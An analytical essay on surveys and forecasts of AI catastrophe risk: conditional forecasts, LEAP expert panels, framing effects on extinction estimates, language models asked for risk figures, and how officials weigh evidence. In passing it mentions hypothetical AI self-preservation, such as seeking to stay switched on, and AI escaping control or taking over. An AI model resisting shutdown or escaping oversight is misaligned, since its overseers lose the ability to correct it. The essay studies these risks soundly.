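An expert who holds exactly these views, and who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. (This ignores an intermediate scenario.) If the events of 2026 convince the expert that the two are equally likely, the estimate should rise to 6%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises the estimate by only half because slow progress also carries some risk.

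The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for a catastrophe of about the same size. The two groups contain different people, and LEAP's includes many economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried. LEAP's organisers could measure a change in views by asking the same panel the question again.

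The expected benefits are large, but much smaller than some arguments for accepting risk assume. Experts expect advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% recently, and they see a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more. Forecasts of average life satisfaction around the world hardly rise in any scenario, from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Jones considered lives of 200 years, and Bostrom considered lives of about 1,400. Their arguments depend on medical progress far beyond what the median expert on this panel expects.

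By a crude estimate, the expected deaths from rapid progress could be close to the number it prevents. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which amounts to at least 65 million expected deaths at today's population. If it also prevents 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases, it saves about 65 million people in 57 years. Counting other diseases would favour rapid progress, while counting catastrophes that kill far more than a tenth of humanity would favour slow progress. The estimate also assumes that the pace of progress causes both differences, which the forecasts don't establish.

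### What a conditional forecast says about cause

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event in the worlds where another happens, and those worlds may differ in other ways too. In Alexander's example, someone asks in 2025 whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 would both help the Democrats win and continue into 2027. The forecast could be accurate and still give no reason to vote for either party.

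The same thing could happen with AI if countries race each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race, and that a race raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80%. Suppose also that a race leads companies to cut corners on safety, so that the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without one, whatever the pace of progress. Then 80% of the worlds with rapid progress also have a race, and the risk averages 9% under rapid progress and 3% under slow progress. A forecaster would correctly report that the risk is three times as high under rapid progress, but a law that slowed AI down without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

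In their written reasons, LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. So some of the fivefold difference between 2% and 10% is probably causal, but nobody knows how much. Treating the whole difference as causal would make r, the fraction of the AI risk that a delay removes in the small model of delay, equal to 0.8. That would be far too high for a one-year delay, which doesn't turn rapid progress into slow progress.

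Forecasters could better estimate causal effects by holding more conditions fixed, for instance by comparing rapid and slow progress only in worlds with a race. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to work through. AI forecasters could handle that many, but Alexander reports that in tests about a year earlier they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers are now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to measure how well AI forecasters answer conditional questions, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what it causes.

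### Similar forecasts, different policies

Conditional questions also help locate the source of a disagreement. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy both unconditionally and under each scenario.

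Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth if AI progress is slow. The first gives rapid progress a 60% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, for an overall forecast of 2.6%. The second gives it a 40% chance but expects 6% growth, for an overall forecast of 3.6%. If they agreed on a 50% chance of rapid progress, their forecasts would be 2.5% and 4%, and the gap would widen from 1 point to 1.5. If they instead agreed that rapid progress would bring 4.5% growth, the gap would shrink to half a point, so they disagree mainly about what AI would do to the economy.

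Karger and colleagues applied a more general version of this reasoning, called a variance decomposition, to the experts' long-run forecasts. They found that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from beliefs about how soon it will exist. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. Even so, most of the economists' forecasts stayed near historical trends, because they expected slow adoption, an ageing population and other obstacles to hold growth back. Under rapid progress, they forecast growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults working or seeking work from 62% to 55% by 2050, with a much wider range of plausible outcomes. This resembles the 2023 debate on existential risk, where both sides expected AI to outperform people by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow, so impressive new models can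 resolve only part of either dispute.

The median member of every group forecast annual growth of 2.5%, but the groups wanted different policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public favoured both targeted and broad measures. Since the groups' growth forecasts were so similar, the difference is probably due more to values or to beliefs about whether the policies work. Participants also predicted how six policies would affect growth and employment, both in general and under rapid progress. But the headline support figures are broken down by group, not by scenario, so they don't show whether an economist who opposes a basic income today would support one if progress became rapid.

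Surveys can also ask about policy positions without asking for a risk estimate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. It may have, but one survey can show only how common a view is now, not whether it has spread.

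In the LEAP survey wave that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected a restriction early cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and new EU powers due in August, while those who expected one later thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

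Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count under the Forecasting Research Institute's rule because the models were already on the market, and the institute was right to apply the rule as written. Still, anyone who took the forecast to mean that serious government intervention was probably years away found out within the week that they were wrong.

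### Who answers

Differences between groups of respondents are much larger than any revision LEAP has recorded. The four groups below answered similar questions.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 5% |
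| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, by 2100 | 25% |
| Language models, 2026 | Same as for AI researchers | 10% |

The safety leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on such risks, and 59 of them agreed in February 2026 to make their answers public. Half gave estimates between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible seldom work on reducing it, so a high median was almost guaranteed. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then circulated memos promoting some of them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

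Some attendees also meant different things by the same number. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. High estimates also did not make AI takeover a priority for more spending. When asked where the field should direct more effort, 73% chose the danger of people using AI to seize power, while respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over. They were judging where extra money would help most, and a large risk can rank low on that measure if it already gets a lot of attention.

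Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts about their beliefs and knowledge to try to explain the disagreement. Most were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and thought catastrophic risks were overstated. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, apparently including a fair number of the 43% who called those risks overstated.

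The least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of the idea, which doesn't fit the detailed results. Field concludes that safety advocates should begin by explaining basic concepts.

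That advice assumes that learning the concepts makes people more concerned, but concern may equally lead people to learn them. Some of the correlation between familiarity and concern would also come from including safety researchers, who were both knowledgeable and worried. Ignorance can't fully explain scepticism either, since the sceptics in the 2023 debate spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and barely changed their views. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. If uninterested people were the least likely to reply, familiarity with the concepts is even lower than the survey found.

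Surveying language models avoids the problem of respondents losing interest, but it is hard to say whose opinion the models give. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question that researchers were asked in 2023. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the 1,321 human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher. Estimates did rise with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

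The models' agreement is closer to one opinion repeated with small variations than to agreement among 241 independent experts, because the models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include earlier surveys. In their explanations, 18% referred to polls or experts. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo that material, as altered by the companies' later training. An official who used the answers to check a survey of researchers might therefore be consulting the same survey twice.

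The Forecasting Research Institute takes models' forecasts more seriously, partly because one model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions in July 2026. Its automated dashboard reports the median forecast of four leading models. In September that median was 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with 2% and 5% from LEAP's experts. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. For models, as for people, accuracy on questions that are soon resolved is a weak guide to accuracy about 2100. Changes in the dashboard's median also won't always mean that a forecaster has revised its view. The dashboard uses the four highest-scoring eligible models, with no more than one from each family, so the median can change simply because a new model has replaced an old one.

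## Experiments on wording, framing and exposure to arguments

People's estimates of AI risk depend partly on how the question is asked. In the experiment with the largest difference, one group put the chance of extinction by AI at 2% in one format and at 1 in 30 million in another. AI researchers' answers also change with the wording, though much less in the cases tested so far. Headlines and public talks can shift answers too, but it is harder to tell whether those shifts are mistakes or the result of learning something.

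### Percentages and odds

The organizers of the 2022 persuasion tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The organizers then asked the same group again, this time providing ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents now had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

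In a population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. Someone who started at 1 in 30 million would need nine independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, to get past 2%.

AI's share of the estimated risk changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. Officials would have learned much the same from either survey about whether the public considers AI a large part of extinction risk.

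The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so either could have caused the drop. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes a follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The team removed the smallest odds from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may have had little grasp of such small numbers, or may just have meant that the risk was very low.

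Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of human extinction at about 15%. To someone used to percentages between 1 and 99, 15% may feel low.

AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers, doubts that this problem affects its own results much. A researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0% or 1%, but the median answer was 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a tiny number rounded up. These are good arguments against rounding, but they don't rule out that some respondents, like Khan, use a moderate percentage to mean "unlikely". AI Impacts adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, but this is weaker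 evidence because worried people have more reason to think about it.

The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The lightning example shows people how small 1 in 300,000 is, but it contains no information about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that even the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong for accidents, which at least show how well institutions handle dangerous machines.

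Researchers can test which format works better by asking questions with known answers, such as the chance of being killed by a falling fridge. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind in 2024. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers, though Karger wasn't sure the finding would last.

### Four questions for AI researchers

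AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public, but their answers also depend on which question they are asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Each researcher answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and nearly all also answered a broader question about extremely bad outcomes.

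| What researchers estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

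Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third estimate should not exceed the first. Chance would seldom produce such a gap between the means in samples this large, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. Some researchers may also have assumed that AI could not be controlled and estimated only the probability of extinction in that case.

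The doubling of the median overstates the effect. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more people choose 10%. About 51% of those who answered the question about control gave at least 10%, compared with at least 41% on each of the other two questions about extinction.

The fourth row is odder because its mean was much lower than for any of the narrower questions, even though two features of the question should have raised it. "Extremely bad" outcomes include disasters other than extinction, and researchers had to assume that human-level AI would exist. The mean was probably lower because researchers had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which forced them to assign some probability to the good ones.

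Wording affected forecasts of timing even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation is largely a set of tasks, the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues can't say why they differ by about 70 years. Before the question about occupations, researchers had considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

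Some researchers gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave its probability by a fixed year. Consistent answers would imply the same forecast either way, but the forecast wait for AI that outperforms humans at every task was 17 years when researchers gave the year and 34 years when they gave the probability.

Surveys can still detect changes over time despite these effects if the wording stays the same. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, and both 2023 forecasts were earlier. But anyone who compared a 2022 answer in one format with a 2023 answer in the other could have mistaken the effect of the format for a change in respondents' views.

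Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some respondents a definition with an extra example about bias in AI models. The extra example made no significant difference to the answers. Across both versions, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

In October 2025, AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relies on the 2023 figures and lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

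### A vote share reported as a probability

The wording of a question can also mislead people who read the answers. In its first wave, the expert panel LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It then asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

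Critics pointed out that a forecast of vote share is not a probability of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is almost certain to win.

Two experts could both have answered 30% while holding very different views. The first gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects the result to be obvious, with 95% of the panel choosing "rapid" if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, those vote shares average about 30%. The second is almost certain that progress will be moderate but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

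The institute asked about votes because no official statistic measures "the general level of AI progress", whereas a later vote by the panel gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. One of the report's authors at first defended calling the answers probabilities, citing research on this kind of scoring. But by early December 2025 the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

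The correction changes the result of combining these answers with LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, which were 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. If every scenario short of rapid progress carries the 2% risk, the overall estimate is 3.8% with a 23% chance of rapid progress and 2.4% with a 5% chance.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario required considerable AI progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and AI that could handle about half of freelance software jobs of up to eight hours, and panellists could not choose "none of these". The author replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The labels may have pulled forecasts upwards, but testing this would require giving some panellists a different set of scenarios.

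### Mistakes and new information

A consistent person should give the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. At least one of the 17-year and 34-year forecasts must therefore be wrong, though nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The college graduates' estimates of 2% and 1 in 30 million can't both be right either.

Other changes give people a reason to answer differently. Thinking about surgeons before estimating when AI will do every job might remind a researcher that surgery requires physical skill and public trust. If the researcher had overlooked those obstacles, the later date is a better-informed answer. (Public trust is a less good reason, because the survey asked what would be feasible and told researchers to ignore adoption.)

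The examples of small odds may have taught some respondents to think about the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, but others may have just copied the smallest example. A researcher could distinguish these two groups by showing respondents both of their answers and asking which they wanted to keep and why.

How people should respond to a policy message also depends on which estimate its new information concerns. A warning that delay would let China take the lead is mainly about q, the added danger from rivals in the small model of delay, so it could justifiably turn someone against a pause without changing their P(doom). Making the warning sound more alarming without adding facts should not change their estimate of q.

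### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics worry that talk about existential risk distracts people from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first was in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

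Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets differed in subject more than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have.

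| Effect of the existential-risk headlines | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the number of tests.

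The existential-risk headlines had a small effect on readers' views of existential risk. The effect was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, the same as if a quarter of readers had moved up one step and the rest had not moved. In June, on a ten-point version of the scale, the effect was not significant after adjustment.

Only one result in the table points towards distraction, the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harm. It narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and in the larger June experiment the effect was close to zero and in the opposite direction. In February, the headlines about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

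Hoes, in a statement from the University of Zurich, concludes that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce "alertness to present problems". The evidence for that is fairly good, at least for the minutes after reading five headlines. But the original worry is partly about competition for limited money and legislators' time, which the ratings don't measure because a participant can give both kinds of harm the top score. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two would be a harder test.

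The researchers measured support for AI policies in the May experiment, and in February they invited participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The main article reports neither result. It shows that headlines can change beliefs about what AI might do, but not whether those changes affected what people wanted governments to do.

### Jobs, relationships and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the threat to their own lives. They argue that messages about job loss, damage to relationships or mental health do raise concern, and report that tests with 1,063 respondents support this.

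Some of the authors work for organisations that run public campaigns, so they have an interest in finding that changing the message works. But their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely whatever they have just read, so a message about jobs reaches people already inclined to believe it.

More concern about AI need not mean more support for preventing a catastrophe, though. Someone who starts worrying about unemployment may want the government to pay for retraining, which would do nothing to stop a system from escaping control. Another person might come to oppose AI in general and support a pause without changing their P(doom). Researchers can tell these reactions apart only if they ask about each danger and each policy separately, rather than about concern in general.

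### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public event at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

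*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed anonymous surveys both before and after the event, which about 180 people attended. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

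The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was because the ranges are wide.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
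| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

There was no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated talk. Still, it is hard to see what besides the event would have moved so many people in the same direction in about an hour. A more serious doubt is that people may have changed their answers without changing their beliefs. After hearing a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone, some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. Kestin and Soares report no later survey, so the change may also have faded within days.

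The reported likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 compares the observed split of 29 increases and 6 decreases with what would be expected if increases and decreases were equally likely. It is strong evidence that answers tended to rise, but it doesn't measure the strength of the case for AI catastrophe or distinguish persuasion from social pressure.

The pattern by familiarity fits the earlier debates, in which people who already knew the arguments seldom changed their estimates much. People at every level of familiarity began with similar estimates, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise from the well-informed starting out more worried. Newcomers may have moved more because the arguments were new to them, or because they couldn't yet think of the objections. In the second case, some of the 12-point change would probably disappear as they read more. Attendees rated their prior familiarity after the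 event, when the talk could have changed their idea of how much there was to know. Two experts each moved down one range, which is too little to establish a trend.

People's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those with little familiarity gained the most, 0.80 points. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence, and they take this as more evidence of genuine updates. That interpretation seems generous, because an hour with a persuasive speaker can make people surer of a view whether or not they have good grounds for it.

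The result doesn't transfer directly to less worried audiences. The group's mean rose by 6.4 points from near 50%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.3. The same change in odds would take someone at 5% to only 6.4%. The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

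After the event, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. This is the closest the Harvard survey comes to measuring policy support. But attendees gave up nothing by agreeing and did not commit to any particular measure, so they could strongly agree and still oppose a pause.

### From the public to experts and officials

As of September 2024, Karger's team hadn't tried the odds experiment on superforecasters or domain experts. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect in those groups, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but the public's estimates fell by a factor of about 600,000, so even a much smaller effect could matter. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 3% would become 0.003%.

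The 2023 survey shows that wording affects AI researchers' answers, but its variations were much milder than a list of small odds, so it doesn't show how they would respond to one. In November 2025 one of LEAP's organisers said that the panel would include its own tests of framing, which should provide better evidence about experts.

Officials usually get their numbers from other people's surveys. One accurate briefing could report researchers' mean estimate of disaster from the 2023 survey as 9% and another as 19.4%, depending on which question the writer chose. In the high-rivalry version of the small model, delay is worthwhile only if P(doom) is above 17%, so an official using that model would proceed after reading the first briefing and delay after reading the second. An official can guard against this by asking for the exact question and the answers to any similar ones.

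Karger recommends running a calculation with both high and low estimates to see whether the conclusion changes. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its risks, and the results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' figures or the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people should be less sure of a recommendation when it depends on which estimates are used.

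Karger also suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold might support many of the same policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm. He leaves open whether changing the format of a question would change the actions people favour. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or in odds, then asking everyone whether they would accept a six-month delay in new AI models to allow for safety tests. If people who wrote "1 in 30 million" supported the delay as often as those who wrote "2%", their estimates probably did not determine their policy positions.

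## Studies of how officials and legislators respond to evidence

Officials revise their beliefs when they see research, and in one large experiment Brazilian mayors who heard about research later changed policy. But the best experiments on policymakers concern school enrolment, tax collection and outsourcing. Studies of officials and AI mostly record opinions or attention, so it is hard to tell whether anyone changed their estimate of the risk.

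### How much weight officials give a new study

Vivalt and Coville questioned 400 people for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs* (2023), at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters, and by video. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of development agencies.

Participants considered programmes to raise school enrolment, such as cash payments to families, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects, saw hypothetical results from two more studies, and then gave new probabilities. Vivalt and Coville randomly made one result two percentage points better or worse than the participant had expected. They also varied the confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is, so that some participants saw narrow ones, some saw wide ones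 and some saw none.

The researchers used the answers to calculate how much weight each person gave the new results, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means adopting them outright. The average weight was 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. When the researchers kept only the weights between 0 and 1, which are easiest to interpret, the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. The bias towards good news is therefore probably real but could be quite small.

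Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, although that result was noisier. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both biases would affect someone who read six new studies of cash payments, whose results were invented to resemble the real evidence. The biased reader would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for a consistent reader. The biased reader's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, so overconfidence is the bigger problem in this simulation.

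Policymakers were initially more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the groups revised their beliefs, and suspect that the groups' initial beliefs differed because they had seen different evidence. The experiment included only about 84 policymakers, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

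Elected politicians gave research a similar amount of weight. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, in exchange for the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. In the first round they gave the study a weight of about 0.37.

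Officials varied a lot around this average. About 28% didn't change their beliefs, and 15% moved away from the result. Some of this variation may come from rounding, because officials could report their beliefs only in fairly large steps.

The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly as much as their size justified. A study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under simple assumptions, officials should have given it 11 times as much weight relative to their existing beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

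Hjort and colleagues found no bias towards good news among the Brazilian officials they studied. They estimated the extra weight the officials gave good news at 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.13, so the officials could still have had a small bias like the one Vivalt and Coville found.

### From a new belief to a new policy

In a second experiment, at a convention for newly elected mayors in Brazil, Hjort and colleagues invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several rigorous studies showing that such letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

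In the comparison group, 32% used reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so being invited raised the use of reminders by about 4 points. The smaller number is the better guide to what a briefing programme will achieve, since officials can invite people but can't make them attend.

Research on the letters' effectiveness most likely caused the change, because the mayors and their tax officials also came to believe that such letters work better than they had thought. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked just as well, or that some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist. They also didn't ask the mayors for their beliefs before the session, so the experiment can't show whether the mayors who changed their beliefs were the same ones who changed their policies.

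Vivalt and Coville studied the same question by having 308 of their participants divide real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. The organisers later picked one participant at random and carried out that person's choice. Participants who saw larger effects for cash payments gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave cash payments 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more. So people who seemed rather insensitive to uncertainty when they reported their beliefs still responded to it when they allocated money, roughly as Lohn hopes officials will when the evidence on AI is limited.

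### When the evidence is unwelcome

Outsourcing is more contentious than tax reminders, and Danish politicians often misread simple tables about it. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues surveyed 954 city councillors, 39% of all those in Denmark. The councillors first said whether they thought public bodies or private companies should provide public services. Some of them then saw this fictitious table and had to choose the better school.

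| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| Private school | 47 | 9 | 84% |

(The councillors did not see the last column.)

Some councillors were told that a private school did better than a public school, although the public school had more satisfied parents. Others saw the two labels swapped, and a comparison group saw only "School A" and "School B". A similar experiment used satisfaction with road maintenance.

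Without the political labels, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their views. With the labels, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the correct answer strongly suited their politics, but only 38% to 61% did when it strongly conflicted with their politics. The question was only about which of these two schools had done better, so any good reasons a councillor may have had to doubt that private schools are better in general did not change the correct answer.

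In a third experiment, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures on medical rehabilitation, all favouring the same provider. Their politics affected their answers at least as much when they saw more rows. The increase was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons, so the experiment doesn't establish that evidence generally makes politicians more stubborn. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a bias of similar size, though *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that politicians resist attempts to correct the bias more than the public does.

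In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the Danish team, still expect evidence to change political attitudes eventually, because politicians lose credibility if they deny clear facts for years. They may be right, but a survey that lasts a few minutes can't test this.

### What officials think about AI

The best repeated survey of officials about AI is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a separate random sample of 504 about six months after the release.

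Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly. It rose in both parties, but much more among Republicans, a majority of whom now supported it. A change in the party mix doesn't explain the overall rise, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who support regulation less than Democrats do. Hatz and colleagues don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT alone, because much else happened that year.

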